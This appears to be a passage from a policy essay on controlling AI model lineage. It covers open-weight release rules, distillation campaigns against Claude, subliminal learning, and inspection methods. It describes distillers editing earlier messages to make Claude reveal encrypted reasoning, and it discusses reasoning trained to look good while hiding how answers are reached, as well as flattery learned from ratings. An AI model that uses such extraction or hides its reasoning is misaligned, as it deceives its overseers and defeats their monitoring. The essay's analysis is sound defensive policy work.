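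### Five rules for publishing weights

A drafter choosing among restrictions needs to know what users and researchers would lose. AISI lists the main benefits of open weights. Users can run a model privately, without sending data to its provider, and can adapt it to their work. The provider can't change or withdraw it, which would have mattered to Anthropic's customers in June. Some safety research, including part of AISI's own, needs access to the weights. Price matters too. According to Uren, the congressional report found that American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token as Chinese ones, though it did not estimate what companies spend when they run open models themselves.

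Withholding the weights of all models above a threshold is the only option that lets the developer monitor, repair and withdraw every copy of its most capable models. It also gives up most of the benefits of open weights at the frontier and makes everyone who uses frontier models depend on a few providers. According to Just Security, shutting down American open-weight development would probably redirect users to Chinese models without slowing China.

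A compute threshold would also miss many of the models at issue. In Epoch AI's data, Kimi K2.5, GLM-4.7 and DeepSeek-V3.2 each took between 4 × 10²⁴ and 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, so a ban starting at 10²⁵ FLOP would cover none of them. A capability threshold would work better here than it does for licensing, because the model already exists and can be tested when its developer asks to publish it.

There is also a commercial argument for restricting open weights. *Open Models, Closed Minds* (Truth on the Market, 2026) disputes policy writer Dean Ball's claim that open weights are "inherently decelerationist" because they discourage investment in frontier models. It argues that Ball misunderstands how markets create value, and recommends keeping a mix of open and closed models. Someone who wants frontier development to slow down might welcome the reduced investment Ball describes.

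**Delayed release.** A developer could offer a model as a hosted service first and publish the weights later, once defenders have had time to prepare. The length of the delay is hard to set. With the frontier advancing 14 points a year, a frontier model published after three months is 3.5 points behind the leader. That is well ahead of existing open models if they trail by 8, but defenders have had only three months to prepare. After a year, the model is 14 points behind the leader and 6 points worse than the open models already available, so few people would want it.

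*An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, from the Manhattan Institute, a think tank, proposes offering AI companies protection from antitrust law as an incentive for scheduled releases. The companies want this protection so that they can cooperate on security. Those that accept it would have to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after independent risk tests. The proposal concedes that the models would have to be good enough to beat Chinese alternatives, safe enough to publish and no threat to the companies' intellectual property, and that the range of models that meet all three conditions may be narrow.

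The authority could allow a model's release after testing modified versions of it. Testers would remove the model's refusals, give it tools and try to improve it, much as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. This targets dangerous models and allows the rest to be released. Tech Policy Press similarly calls a ban on open models a terrible idea but argues that they should still have to meet requirements to reduce risk. However, a test covers only the methods and budget of the people who run it. Someone may find a better training method a year later, or merge the model with another that nobody had tested alongside it. Because the release is permanent, the authority should refuse a model that barely passes.

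*Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, proposes combining technical safeguards with new standards and better preparation by society. Preparation also protects against models that no authority tested. Published safeguards can't be relied on alone, since fine-tuning can remove many of them.

Giving only vetted researchers access to the weights keeps much of the research benefit and lets outsiders find faults that the developer missed. It does little for a company that wants cheap, private software, and somebody has to decide who counts as a researcher. Sending each institution its own copy would be risky. If 200 institutions each had an independent 1 percent chance of leaking the weights in a year, the chance of at least one leak would be 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87 percent. Researchers could instead work on the developer's or the authority's servers, with tools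 that let them examine the weights but not take them away.

Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* argues that the larger danger is a government that favors one kind of model, which could harm innovation and give officials power over access to information. This argument for unrestricted release is strongest for models well behind the frontier, where a ban would remove useful software and hide little that isn't already public. It is weaker for a model with a new dangerous ability, because releasing the weights too early can't be undone.

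A sequestration rule could let developers release any weights freely and still require a license from anyone who uses them to found a frontier line. This would control who founds new lines but leave harm done by the released models themselves to other laws. The best compromise seems to be to require testing before release only for models near the frontier. Most models would keep the benefits of open release, and an authority would have one chance to block a dangerous model before losing control of its weights. Drafters should still expect some dangerous derivatives and plan for them.

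### Where governments stand

In July 2024, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration advised the government not to restrict open weights yet but to monitor their risks. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged open-weight development. The EU's AI Act exempts providers of free and open-source general-purpose models from some documentation duties, unless the model carries systemic risk. The exemption requires a license that lets people use, change and redistribute the model. A developer whose license forbids frontier training might therefore lose the exemption, which is another reason to put the ban in a statute.

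In August 2026, the White House showed AI companies a framework for testing advanced models before release. According to Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), companies would voluntarily submit closed American models with the most advanced hacking abilities, while American open-weight models are left out, though a breakthrough could bring them in later. The omission is odd on safety grounds, since a developer can repair a closed model after release if the tests missed something, but cannot repair copies of an open-weight model that others have downloaded. The administration had not published the framework by mid-October, and Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, lists which models it covers among the points that remained unclear.

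American officials worry more about where open weights come from. In July, Uren (2026) wrote in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* that the US seemed certain to add some Chinese technology companies to its trade blacklist, the Entity List. By October, the US had not added any over distillation. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes a mix of technical defenses, procurement bans and support for domestic competitors instead. The administration has also considered making American companies disclose their use of Chinese models, according to The Straits Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*.

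The congressional report, published in November, recommends that the US build up its own open-weight models. In *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*, Dille (2026) reported on December 2 that the Business Software Alliance had asked lawmakers to keep such models available. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January. In *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) think voters gave the party a mandate to act on AI but say it is unclear what form this will take.

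On October 16, two Chinese ministries proposed requiring export licenses for the core technology of large models, including their weights. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that the rules would cover a model that met any one of three thresholds: 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute, two trillion weights, or a place in the world's top ten on measures such as performance or usage. No Chinese model was thought to have reached the compute threshold, but four had passed the threshold for weights.

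China's draft AI export curbs don't apply to technology that is already public, so companies have a reason to publish new models before the curbs take effect. Later releases may also face little obstacle. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* reports that exports involving open-source AI could get automatic licenses, and that foreigners could keep using Chinese models through apps and websites. The proposal would let Beijing stop future releases, but it doesn't show that Beijing intends to do so.

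### What a national rule can do about foreign weights

A country can't stop a foreign developer from publishing a model, and it can hardly stop its own residents from downloading it. Just Security argues that export controls fit open models poorly because a developer would have to identify every user, which defeats the purpose of open access. A training license avoids these problems because it regulates what people build inside the country, wherever their starting weights came from.

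For example, Anysphere, the American company behind the Cursor coding tool, built its coding model Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5. Since no authority licensed Kimi K2.5, the second draft of the threshold counts all the computation used to train it from random starting weights, which Epoch AI estimates at 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. With the threshold at 10²⁵, Anysphere could have added 4.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, worth about $6 million at the chip prices used earlier, before it needed a license. The biggest Chinese training runs used roughly 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, according to ChinaTalk, which is already above the threshold. A company that started from one of those models would therefore need a license to add more than the exempt 10²³ FLOP, which costs about $140,000.

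Foreign developers may not say how much computation they used, so the authority should publish its own estimate for each widely used model. It should also decide when a license holder may use a foreign model as a parent. The draft rule bans derivatives and weights changed after release, but it would let a license holder start from an untouched copy of Kimi, even though no authority had examined it. A fault in that copy would enter the licensed line.

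Chip controls can slow training abroad. On November 16, 2026, the US government issued rules to restrict remote access to advanced American chips (Associated Press, *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access*, 2026). Such rules may reduce the number of strong models that foreign companies can train and publish, but they have no effect on copying a finished model and little effect on fine-tuning that needs little compute.

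A clause for published weights could read:

*Anyone who uses published weights to produce a frontier model needs a training license, wherever the weights were published and whatever their release terms allow. A merged model is a derivative of each of its parents. A license holder may start from published weights only if nobody has changed them since release and they have passed the tests required of its own reserved models. A developer may publish weights near the frontier only after the authority has tested versions modified by skilled outsiders.*

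Anysphere could keep selling Composer 2 under this clause. To build a frontier model, it would need a license and, because Composer 2 is itself a derivative, would have to start from random weights or an original release that had passed the tests. A competitor abroad could continue from Composer-like weights without permission, unless its own government had a similar rule. The home country could bar that competitor from selling the resulting model there, but the competitor could publish the weights instead.

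## Controlling what passes from deployed models into new training

A rule about weights does not restrict distillation, in which a deployed model's answers can shape a new model without any transfer of weights, much as RNA can reach a mouse's sperm without any body cell entering the germline. License holders deliberately do something similar when they train new models on conversations, ratings and text from their current ones.

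### What a student model learns from its teacher

In distillation, the student learns more from each word if it has the teacher's probabilities as well as its text. Suppose that at one point in a biology answer, the teacher gives "mitosis" a 60 percent chance of coming next, "division" 30 percent and "growth" 10 percent. The finished text contains only one of these words. A student with access to all three probabilities can instead minimize

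*L* = −Σ *q*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ

where *q*ᵢ is the teacher's probability for word *i* and *p*ᵢ is the student's. One example then provides what the student would otherwise need many samples to estimate. A hosted service can withhold the probabilities, so distillers make up for them with volume.

Distillers also try to collect the teacher's written reasoning. A final answer of "17" gives the student very little to imitate, but two pages of working give it an example of every step. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* quotes Anthropic as calling transcripts of Claude's reasoning "the most valuable kind of data" for distillers.

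A teacher model can also grade answers. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the Chinese developer DeepSeek had Claude score answers against a rubric, and those scores could serve as rewards in reinforcement learning. A student model trained this way learns to write what Claude scores highly, even though it may never see text that Claude wrote. Distillers also use hosted models to generate practice tasks. A rule that covers only imitation, as New York's deleted distillation clause did, would miss both methods.

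The student misses whatever the distiller's questions don't bring out, and Hintze's small child model failed to pick up most of what its parent knew. Safeguards are easy to lose because someone collecting programming examples rarely asks for help with a weapon, so the data contain few refusals. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) says that Claude's safeguards do not transfer to distilled models. It also says that distillation can help a student gain dangerous biological or hacking abilities even when the exchanges contain little about those subjects. This is plausible if the student's general reasoning improves, but the finding comes from Anthropic's own research, and the company has a commercial interest in stopping distillation.

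Anthropic gives the open-weight model GLM-5.3 as an example, saying that Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, extracted hacking skills from leading American models to develop it. The Tribune reports that a US government center rated GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model at hacking so far. That rating is evidence of the model's ability, but not of how it acquired that ability.

### The accusations of 2026

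On February 12, OpenAI sent a memo to the US House committee on competition with China, accusing DeepSeek of using distillation to "free-ride" on American developers' work (Taipei Times, 2026). According to The News, OpenAI said that accounts linked to DeepSeek employees had reached its models through third-party services that hid where the requests came from, and that these employees had written code to collect outputs automatically.

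Anthropic published its own accusation on February 23, with counts of exchanges (a request and its reply). Two later accusations concerned Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models.

| Developer accused | Exchanges with Claude | When |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reported in February 2026 |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Reported in February 2026 |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Reported in February 2026 |
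| Alibaba | Over 28.8 million | April 22 to June 5, 2026 |
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July 2026 |

The two Alibaba figures cover overlapping periods and cannot be added together. The smaller comes from a letter to two senators, which Kundu (2026) describes in *Anthropic accuses China's Alibaba of stealing Claude's AI capabilities*. The larger comes from Anthropic's September report, in which the company said it had disrupted campaigns by seven Chinese labs since February.

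Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so distillers go through resellers, which open accounts with false identities, stolen payment cards or stolen credentials. The campaigns reported in February used about 24,000 accounts, with roughly 670 exchanges per account. Alibaba's campaign peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or about 860 a day per account. The campaign added a fixed instruction to each request that made Claude write out its reasoning before answering.

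Anthropic attributed the February campaigns through IP addresses, payment methods and data attached to the requests, and in some cases other companies had seen the same activity. It traced DeepSeek's accounts to individual researchers and matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. This evidence can show who sent the requests, but it is weaker evidence of how they used the answers. The MiniMax case is the strongest because Anthropic detected the campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

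The number of exchanges is also a poor measure of how much a student model gained. If Alibaba's exchanges averaged 2,000 tokens, they totaled about 3 × 10¹¹ tokens, less than 1 percent of the 36 trillion used to train its small Qwen3-0.6B model. Coding sessions can be much longer, but the total still fits a large fine-tuning program better than a replacement for pretraining, and Anthropic says Alibaba used the transcripts for fine-tuning. DeepSeek's count is small, but a few well-chosen grading tasks may help a student model more than many routine answers.

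Of the accused companies, none of the three named in February had responded publicly when TechInformed reported the accusations, and Z.ai did not immediately answer Reuters in October. China has rejected the American claims and threatened "countermeasures" if the United States uses them to hold back Chinese AI, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026).

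The main outside assessment came in September from the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. It describes distillation as the core of their development strategy and says the Chinese government probably knew about it. It also disputes DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million because it excludes the cost of acquiring distilled data.

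The advisory supports the companies' account, but the agencies serve a government that is competing with China, and one of their lists can't be right as written. It includes GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after R1 came out. DeepSeek could have used GPT-5 for later versions of its models.

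American developers also train on the output of Chinese models. Tom's Hardware cites a South China Morning Post report that Thinking Machines used several models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, to generate early training data for its Inkling model. Kimi's weights are public, so a developer can run it privately, leaving Moonshot no traffic to monitor. The Tom's Hardware article also notes that critics could accuse OpenAI and Anthropic of training on pirated books and articles collected from the web. A drafter should therefore separate fraud, such as using stolen payment cards, from the wider question of who may train on whose text.

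### Bills aimed at foreign distillers

In April 2026 the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, issued a memo on distillation by foreign companies. He warned that distilled products can appear to match American ones on selected benchmarks at a fraction of the cost, ASIS International reports. The administration promised a crackdown, according to NPR's *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese firms 'exploiting' U.S. AI models* (2026). But as of mid-October, Zhou had found no comprehensive federal policy aimed specifically at distillation.

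Representative Bill Huizenga's Deterring American AI Model Theft Act would require the government to identify Chinese and Russian organizations that improperly copy American models through queries, and to consider sanctioning them through the Commerce Department's trade blacklist or the president's emergency economic powers. The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms* reports that the draft also encourages a center where companies and the government could share signs of an attack. The bill was not yet law on November 15, when Hansen (2026) urged Congress to pass it in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*. A milder bipartisan bill from October would produce federal guidance on distillation attacks (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*).

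The Senate's proposed defense bill has the most useful definition for a sequestration rule. Its section 1651 would bar the Defense Department from using models from listed Chinese developers. Zhou explains that it also covers "derivative models", including those substantially derived from one of the listed developers' models through distillation. A student model could therefore count as a derivative even if it took no weights from its teacher. The word "substantially" could be hard to apply, because buyers may have no way to find out how much of a model's training text came from a particular teacher.

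These bills would punish foreign companies or restrict government purchases, but none would limit what an American license holder may use to train its next frontier model.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A model trained on another model's text can sometimes pick up a trait that the text never mentions, an effect that Cloud and colleagues (2025) called subliminal learning. A developer who removes anything harmful from AI-written text before training on it may therefore still pass on a harmful trait. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the experiment, in which a researcher instructs a teacher model to display a trait, such as an obsession with cats, and has it continue sequences of numbers like "845, 778, 982". The researcher then fine-tunes a student model on the numbers alone. When later asked about its favorite animal, the student may choose the cat and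 even reply in cat puns.

Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably when they fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1-class models through OpenAI's service, and also showed it in a Qwen model with 7 billion weights. Schrodi and colleagues (2025) later showed it in a Google Gemma model with 4 billion weights. The effect occurs mainly when teacher and student share a starting model.

A small calculation suggests why that matters. It is easiest when fine-tuning, not an instruction, gave the teacher its trait. Let both models start from the same weights, and let the teacher's weights then move by a small amount δ. On some input, the teacher's output changes by about *g* · δ, where *g* records how sensitive the output is to each weight. A student trained to match the teacher on that input moves its own weights by

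Δ = η(*g* · δ)*g*

where η is the step size. How far the student moves in the teacher's direction depends on

Δ · δ = η(*g* · δ)²

which is never negative. Take a model with two weights, and let *g* = (1, 2), δ = (0.3, 0.1) and η = 0.1. The student moves by (0.05, 0.1), and Δ · δ is 0.025. The input could be about cats or about numbers, and the student would still move partly toward the teacher. If the student had started from other weights, its sensitivities would be different and the square would disappear, so the step could go either way. The calculation covers one small step and doesn't show that the trait will become noticeable.

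*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes subliminal learning to LoRA, a common type of adapter built from two small tables. If that is right, developers that train all the weights have less reason to worry about it. The paper concentrates on open models because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its service fine-tunes. This makes the explanation harder to check for the models in which Cloud and colleagues reliably found the effect.

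Rivals' models usually have different starting weights, so subliminal learning should be a minor concern when Alibaba distills Claude. It is a bigger concern for the sequestration rule, because the copy that a license holder reserves for building successors is also the starting model for every version it deploys. If a developer fine-tunes the reserved copy on math problems written by a deployed version that customer feedback has made more flattering, the problems may bring some of the flattery back into the licensed line even if they look clean. The published examples use planted traits, so they show that this can happen but not how often a real fault would spread.

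### What developers feed back into their own models

License holders have good reasons to let their deployed models influence the next generation. Conversations show where a model fails. If thousands of nurses have to rephrase the same question about drug doses, the developer can collect those questions, write good answers and train the next model on them.

Ratings have a more automatic effect. In a common method, users or paid raters compare two answers, and the developer trains a separate model to give each answer a score *r* such that

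probability that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + *e*^−(*r*_A − *r*_B))

Reinforcement learning then trains the next model to earn high scores. Suppose that flattering the user adds 0.5 to an answer's score. People will choose the flattering version 62 percent of the time, and the next model will learn to flatter unless something else in its training discourages it. Customers' tastes therefore influence the next generation, even though the rule on weights was meant to keep out the effects of selection by users.

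Synthetic data are training texts that a model writes. A developer might have its current model write a million programming exercises and solutions, run each solution, and train its next model on those that work. This method can produce far more examples than people could write, and the examples need not contain anyone's private information. The method works best where a program can check the answer. No simple check exists for honesty or good judgment, so the new model may copy the old one's mistakes in those areas.

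Reasoning transcripts pose a particular risk when they are reused in training. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* concerns incidents in which training put pressure on the reasoning that Claude writes before an answer (the "CoT", or chain of thought). Such pressure can teach a model to write reasoning that looks good but hides how it reached its answer. Redwood Research warns that a later model could partly inherit this habit if a developer uses such transcripts to begin training that model's reasoning. The incidents don't show that any model has inherited it.

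AI-written code influences the next model without being part of its training text. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that Claude wrote over 80 percent of the code merged into the company's shared software in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. This self-reported figure doesn't show how much of the code is in software that trains models or how carefully anyone reviewed it. A few lines in the program that scores a model's answers may affect the next model more than thousands of lines in a billing system.

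In September, Anthropic also said that Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI research and development as of August, up from under 1 percent in February. On the company's scale, "leads" means that people still supervise the work, and they may still choose the goals and reject bad results. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so the models' errors could affect the result.

AI-written code can make training safer, for instance by adding tests that a busy engineer would have skipped, but it can also spread a fault to many models. If an AI writes the filter that selects training documents, and the filter mistakenly drops most examples of a model admitting an error, every model trained with it will learn less about admitting errors. An inspector who checked only the parent weights would miss the fault because it is in the filter.

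Code can also pass between companies. Anthropic says Alibaba harvested Claude's reasoning and also used Claude to help build its own training infrastructure and reinforcement-learning environments.

### What each defense stops, and what it costs

The available measures work at different points between the teacher's answer and the student's training.

| Measure | What it makes harder | What gets past it | Cost to ordinary users |
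|---|---|---|---|
| Usage limits | Harvesting through a few accounts | Thousands of accounts with modest use | Companies that run coding agents hit the limit |
| Identity checks | Opening throwaway accounts | Stolen credentials and resold transcripts | Less privacy and slower sign-up |
| Locked reasoning | Collecting the most useful training data | Final answers, grades and tasks | Some developers must rewrite their software |
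| Altered answers | Profiting from harvested text | Distillers who test the quality of what they collect | People wrongly suspected get worse answers |
| Output marking | Hiding where training text came from | Thorough rewriting | A slight constraint on wording |
| Training-data rules | Using forbidden text in a licensed lab | Developers abroad | Little directly, though new models may cost more |

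Distillation needs many requests, so usage limits would raise a distiller's costs, but they would also block honest companies whose software makes thousands of requests a day. With a cap of 100 exchanges a day per account, Alibaba would have needed 30,000 accounts at its peak. But Anthropic found a single reseller network that ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation with other customers' requests.

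Identity checks make it harder for distillers to get accounts. Anthropic tightened them for educational accounts, security research programs and startups, which distillers had exploited most, so students and small companies bear much of the inconvenience. Providers can also look for suspicious patterns, and Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists constant use with no idle periods and new subscriptions that quickly reach their maximum. A legitimate agent working overnight could show the same patterns.

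Neither measure stops someone from buying transcripts of real customers' conversations, which Anthropic says resellers often save without the customers' knowledge. Anthropic also says DeepSeek, Xiaomi and Moonshot fed their own users' conversations into Claude and trained on the replies. Some of those conversations contained names, email addresses and company data. Privacy law could apply to part of this trade even where a licensing rule can't. The variety of ways to obtain a model's outputs supports the pessimistic title of Uren (2026), *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, at least if the aim is to stop distillation altogether.

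Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains how the company now protects Claude's reasoning. Claude returns its reasoning to a developer's software in encrypted form, and the software sends it back with the next message. Distillers had found that if they edited earlier parts of the conversation, they could get Claude to decrypt the reasoning and print it. The system now checks that everything before the encrypted passage is unchanged, and returns an error if it isn't. The check applies to all accounts on Anthropic's newest Fable and Mythos models, and to accounts opened since August 31, 2026 on four other models.

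Honest developers also edit earlier messages, for example to shorten a long conversation or change which tools the model can use. They can make these edits with new features or by discarding the encrypted reasoning, but discarding it can greatly increase the amount of text they pay for.

On October 12, Anthropic said its measures had cut the amount of reasoning distillers extracted by 90 to 99 percent. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* reports that the company had banned tens of thousands of accounts, and that its filters wrongly flag fewer than 0.1 percent of legitimate requests. KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques* notes that these are the company's own measurements, and that distillers may have moved to other providers. Anthropic admits it doesn't know how long the protection will last, according to Clubic's *Anthropic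 pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs*.

Even a filter with a low error rate can flag many innocent people. Suppose one request in a thousand comes from a distiller and the filter catches them all. Out of a million requests, it correctly flags 1,000 and wrongly flags up to 999 of the 999,000 legitimate ones, so up to about half of the flagged requests are innocent. Clubic reports that since September 24, Anthropic has charged for some blocked requests even when Claude returns nothing. The charge is meant to discourage repeated probing, such as that of one lab that sent over twelve thousand requests, each with a different extraction technique, then used the few that worked in a larger attack. However, customers whose requests are wrongly flagged can be charged too.

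Secretly altering answers is harder to justify. The three agencies recommend subtly changing the answers given to suspected distillers, and Help Net Security says providers can also switch those users to a weaker model without notice. A customer who is wrongly suspected can't appeal a decision they don't know about, and may rely on the worse answer.

In June, a safeguard on Claude Fable 5 secretly limited the model's help with building competing models. Anthropic hid the limits so that users couldn't easily probe them, which let it release the model sooner with few false alarms. It estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic (announcement quoted in Willison, 2026). *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* objected that nobody can draw a clear line between frontier development and other AI research, including safety research. Within a day, Anthropic apologized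 and made the limits visible (Willison, 2026).

Marking a model's output doesn't prevent distillation, but it can help identify the text afterwards. A provider could use a secret key to divide the possible next words into two equal groups at each step and make the model slightly favor one group. In 1,000 words of ordinary text, about 500 would come from the favored group. If 600 do in marked text, the difference is more than six standard deviations, which would almost never happen by chance. Rewriting the text weakens the mark, and a short answer contains too few words for a reliable test. The mark also appears in letters and essays that customers write with the model, so the law should limit who may test for it.

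A rule on training data applies to the developer of the new model and limits what it may use. The rule covers transcripts the developer buys as well as those it collects through fraudulent accounts, and it doesn't require providers to treat every customer as a suspect. It doesn't bind labs abroad, so the provider's own defenses remain the main obstacle for them.

### Which flows to block and which to record

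A compute threshold won't catch most distillation, even though the second draft of the threshold counts the computation used to write training examples. If Claude had a trillion weights, writing 3 × 10¹¹ tokens for Alibaba would have taken about 6 × 10²³ FLOP, only 6 percent of a 10²⁵ FLOP threshold. Model outputs therefore need a separate rule.

For frontier training, the rule should block text, grades and tasks produced by derivatives and by models changed after release. If it blocked only those models' weights, their habits could still enter the licensed line through training data. The block is more urgent when teacher and student share a starting model, because subliminal learning can then pass on habits that reading the data may not reveal.

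The rule should also block material taken from another developer's hosted model without permission, whether the license holder collected it directly or bought it from a reseller. Buyers of anonymous transcripts can't tell which model wrote them, or under what instructions. This restriction protects established companies from competition. To limit that effect, the law could require license holders to sell training rights to their models' outputs on equal terms. A university that distills a small model for use on phones would stay outside the rule because it isn't training a frontier model.

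Other data flows are too useful to forbid. A license holder should be able to train on synthetic data from its reserved copy and on conversations whose users have agreed to this use. It should record which model produced each dataset and what instructions that model had, since in the cat experiment an instruction alone created the trait. This requirement should apply from a low volume of data, because even 150,000 exchanges can include valuable grading work.

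Ratings and AI-written code need a person's approval as well as a record. Before training begins, reviewers should check what a set of ratings rewards and reject the set if flattery earns high scores. For code, they should concentrate on the programs that select data, run training and score answers. If Claude writes most of a company's code, requiring reviewers to examine every line equally closely would either stop the work or become a formality.

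The rules should be lightest for data from the public web, because it contains text written by many AI models, usually unlabeled, and a developer can't reliably remove it all. Developers could still use ordinary web pages, but they would record where and when they collected each batch so that someone could trace a fault later.

In statutory language, the rule might say:

*No one may train a frontier model on text, scores or tasks obtained from a derivative, from a model changed after release, or from another developer's hosted model without that developer's permission. A license holder may use other AI-written material if it records which model produced it and under what instructions. It must have users' consent to train on their conversations. A person must approve ratings before training, and any AI-written change to software that selects data, trains models or scores answers. For text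 collected from the public web, a record of its source and date is enough.*

Under this wording, the developer with the flattering chatbot could still use its math problems, but would need the reserved copy to write them.

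## Checking whether the barrier holds

The draft rules limit which weights and outputs a license holder may use to build a new model. An inspector has to find out whether license holders obey them, and whether anyone without a license is building frontier models too. The work could go in this order:

1. Collect reports of large-scale chip use and compare them with the list of licensed training runs.
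2. For each new frontier model, read the developer's lineage records and test the weights to see whether the records are true.
3. Account for every copy of the reserved weights, and look for copies or descendants elsewhere.
4. Count the unlicensed frontier lines each year, separating new arrivals from successors of lines already found.

### Finding out who is training

At the chip speed used earlier, reaching 10²⁵ FLOP takes about 7 million chip-hours. A cloud company that rents out chips knows who pays for them, how many each customer uses and for how long. The law could require it to report any customer that within three months uses a tenth of that amount, or 700,000 chip-hours.

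A customer would reach that level by running 324 chips nonstop. Weather forecasters and companies that run chatbots might also do this, so the authority should respond to a report with questions rather than an accusation. The traffic between chips can help identify training, because chips that train a model together exchange far more data than chips that answer separate customers. A cloud company can measure this traffic without reading it. The authority also has to add up each customer's use across cloud companies, because a developer could otherwise spread its work over ten of them and stay below the limit at each.

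Many frontier developers own their chips, so chip makers would have to report sales as well. Suppose a company has bought 60,000 chips and its declared sites hold 52,000. The missing 8,000 may be in a warehouse, but they could perform 10²⁵ FLOP in 36 days, so the inspector should check where they are.

The United States briefly had a rule of this kind. President Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP and computing clusters with a top speed of at least 10²⁰ operations per second. Trump revoked it in January 2025. The cluster limit was too high for the thresholds discussed here. A cluster of 10,000 chips, each with a top speed of 10¹⁵ operations per second, is at a tenth of that limit but could reach 10²⁵ FLOP in about a month.

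### Lineage records and how to check them

Rana and Singh want developers of high-impact AI agents to keep lineage records for weights and for other components, including system prompts, memories, tool libraries, adapters, merges, the models that score answers in training, and deployment settings. They cite Continual Harness, a system in which an agent revises its own prompt, skills and memory during one continuous run. An inspector who compared only weights could miss most of those changes.

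The table takes the five properties that Rana and Singh would assess and suggests what an inspector could ask to see for each.

| Property | Evidence to request |
|---|---|
| The system can start new copies | Logs showing who or what started each copy |
| Changes persist | A list of the prompts, memories, tools and adapters that carry over |
| Something produces variation | Records of fine-tuning, merging and self-modification |
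| Some versions do better than others | The benchmarks, sales or usage figures that decide which versions continue |
| The system can act on the outside world | Its accounts, browser access and cloud permissions |

Rana and Singh would also tie release to fixed conditions. An agent could not obtain cloud computing or deploy itself without supervision. Each variant would carry a digital signature that the developer could revoke, and an independent log would record risky actions. They propose these conditions in a letter without testing them, and a developer could still write a false record.

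The authority can check the reserved copy simply by using a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a file. It can record the hash on the day the developer sets the copy aside, then check the file against it before the next training run. Changing even one weight changes the hash. This suits the reserved copy, which nobody is supposed to modify, although Thakur and Khoury (2026) point out in *Training Leaves Traces* that it makes hashes useless for tracing modified models.

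A matching hash shows that the file is intact, but not that the developer trained from it. The inspector can check this by repeating part of the training. The developer saves the weights at intervals and logs the data used in between. The inspector starts from one saved version, trains on the logged data and checks whether the result closely matches the next saved version. The first interval matters most because it shows which parent the run started from.

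A developer could also swap in other weights later, so the inspector should repeat some randomly chosen intervals. If 5 percent of the intervals are false, a sample of 60 has a 95 percent chance of including at least one (1 − 0.95⁶⁰). With 1,000 intervals, repeating that sample would require 6 percent of the original computation, which is a lot for a frontier run. An inspector might always repeat the first interval and use the larger sample only for developers under suspicion.

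### Testing whether two models are related

Outside the licensed companies, records of a model's ancestry are often missing. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) cites a finding that over 60 percent of models on Hugging Face have no documented parent model. Without those records, an inspector has to look for evidence of ancestry in the model's weights.

*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) uses the order of a model's hidden units, the calculating elements inside each layer. If a developer shuffles these units along with their connecting weights, the model still gives the same answers. Similar units should therefore appear in the same positions only by chance when two models start from different random weights, whereas fine-tuning normally preserves the parent's order.

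The test pairs each unit in one model with a similar unit in the other. It then measures how well the pairs preserve the order:

*r* = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*h*(*h*² − 1))

where *h* is the number of units and *d* is the difference between the positions of two paired units. Suppose each model has five units. If units 1 to 5 in the first match units 1, 2, 3, 5 and 4 in the second, *r* is 0.9. If they match units 3, 5, 1, 4 and 2, *r* is −0.3. With thousands of units, a high value is practically impossible by chance.

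Zhu and colleagues tested all 210 pairs among 21 models of the same design and identified all 69 related pairs. They also trained two models on the same data from different random starting weights, and the tests correctly classified them as unrelated. The method gives an exact probability of a false alarm, so an inspector can set a strict limit on it. Among 200,000 comparisons of unrelated models, a limit of 1 percent would produce about 2,000 false alarms, while a limit of one in a billion would almost certainly produce none.

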